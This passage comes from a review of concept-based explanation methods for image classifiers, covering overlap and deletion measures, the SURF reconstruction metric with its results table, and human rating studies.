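Some of the other overlap measures are less reliable. On ImageNet animals, LCBM's bright areas contain the annotated point for 82% of concepts, against 57% for LfCBM. But a larger area is more likely to contain any given point, and the reported averages imply that LCBM's areas are roughly twice as large as the boxes, while LfCBM's are about the same size.

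The deletion scores have weaknesses too. If deleted pixels are turned black, a box over a black beak hides the beak but leaves the area black. The scale also compresses high scores. A change inside the model that lowers one concept score from 0.50 to 0.27 would lower another only from 0.98 to 0.95, so a very confident model can seem less sensitive than it is. This might explain part of VLG-CBM's low figures.

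Even so, on ImageNet animals, VLG-CBM keeps 98.7% of its concept score after the deletion, and LCBM keeps 88.4%. The models evidently predict many parts from the rest of the animal. Similarly, Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP hardly distinguishes birds with a visible tail from birds without one.

LfCBM has better overlap than VLG-CBM but lower precision on all four datasets. Its maps are better placed, but the concepts behind its predictions are more often absent from the image. A user who wants to know why the model chose a class would probably be better off with VLG-CBM's list of concepts, despite its worse maps.

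### Rebuilding the prediction from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose to measure faithfulness without editing any images. If an explanation contains what the model computes, it should be possible to recover the model's output from it. They test methods that discover unnamed concepts in a classifier's last layer and give each one an importance for each class. Their measure, SURF, rebuilds the score for class $i$ as

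$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

where $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present and $\alpha_{i,k}$ its importance. They then compare the rebuilt scores with the real ones for all classes. One of their two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The formula is deliberately simple because a person reading the explanation has to do something similar in their head. Older measures used more complicated reconstructions. Kumar and Ahuja tested three measures on an explanation made from the classifier's own weights, which is perfect by construction, and then replaced parts of it with random numbers. When the importances were random, the measure from a method called ICE still gave a perfect score because it ignores importances. SURF's error rose from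 0 to 0.862, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too.

They then applied SURF to seven methods on a ResNet50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. The last column shows how often the class with the highest rebuilt score was also the classifier's top class.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
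| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Even the best misplaces about a fifth of the probability. ICE nearly always gets the top class right, but its probabilities are far off. For example, the classifier might give a boat 0.95 when the explanation implies only 0.32.

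This verdict depends on how much an explanation should cover. Most of these methods find concepts for each class using only images of that class, but SURF also applies those concepts to images of other classes. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors. Someone who only wants to know why a photograph was classified as a boat may not mind if the same concepts poorly predict its score for "piano".

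The benchmark did not include CE-FAM, CLIP-Dissect or WWW, so its results are no direct evidence about them. The results do show why good localisation cannot guarantee faithfulness. In this test, the last layer has already been reduced to one set of values per image, so position does not affect the score. Two explanations with the same concept strengths and importances would get the same SURF error even if one drew its maps on the boats and the other on the sky.

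SURF can also contradict deletion tests. The paper that introduced HU-MCD used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. Under SURF, this holds only when both methods find few concepts, and MCD scores higher when they find more.

CE-FAM would allow a similar check. One could rebuild the class scores from its concept scores and contributions, then see whether images with a high NRA also have a small reconstruction error. This would test whether localisation is related to faithfulness within one method, on the same images.

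### Studies with people

An explanation can be faithful and still useless to the person reading it. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate the consistency of about 1,000 CFM latents from 1 to 5, with five raters per latent. The raters saw the images that activated each latent most, with the active regions marked. They rated more than half of the latents mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of raters chose at least "somewhat consistent".

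These ratings measure something different from CFM's consistency score on PartImageNet, which looks far worse at about 15%. People saw only the strongest examples and could accept any common theme, while the score also counts weaker examples and requires overlap with a labelled part.

Wittenmayer and colleagues report the ratings and the localisation scores separately. Comparing the two for each latent would show whether people find well-placed concepts easier to understand. With about 1,000 rated latents, even a weak relationship should be detectable.

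In another test, people described latents in one or two words, and their words were closer in meaning to CFM's names than to names drawn at random from its list. The difference was highly significant, but random names are a weak comparison. If CFM had named a latent for boats "harbour", that name would still be closer to people's descriptions than most random names.

Russo and colleagues also collected ratings from 30 people for written reports on how a classifier recognises five classes. Average scores ranged from 4.33 to 4.70 out of 5, depending on how OCCAM's results were organised for the language model that wrote the reports. Russo and colleagues treat these ratings as a check on the language models that also judged the reports, not as a formal user study. The raters judged how well each report fitted a set of images. A report that explained the class "boat" by hulls and sails would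 fit photographs of boats very well, even if the classifier used only the water.

None of these ratings measures whether people understand the classifier better. Testing that would require people to use the explanation for a task, such as spotting the classifier's mistakes or predicting its answer for a new photograph. Results of such studies with saliency maps apply to concept maps only by analogy. The word on a concept map gives users something to compare with the picture, which could help them notice errors. It could also make them trust a prediction too much, because a neat outline labelled "boat" looks like proof that the classifier has detected the boat.

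A test could separate these effects by changing only the placement of the maps. One group would see CE-FAM's maps and contributions for a set of photographs. A second group would see the same words and contributions, but with accurate outlines from a segmentation model. Both groups would then predict the classifier's output for edited photographs, such as a boat on a lawn. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% correct predictions would take about 1,500 independent answers per group. If the second group preferred its explanations but predicted no more accurately, better localisation would have made the maps more pleasant to read without making the classifier easier to understand.
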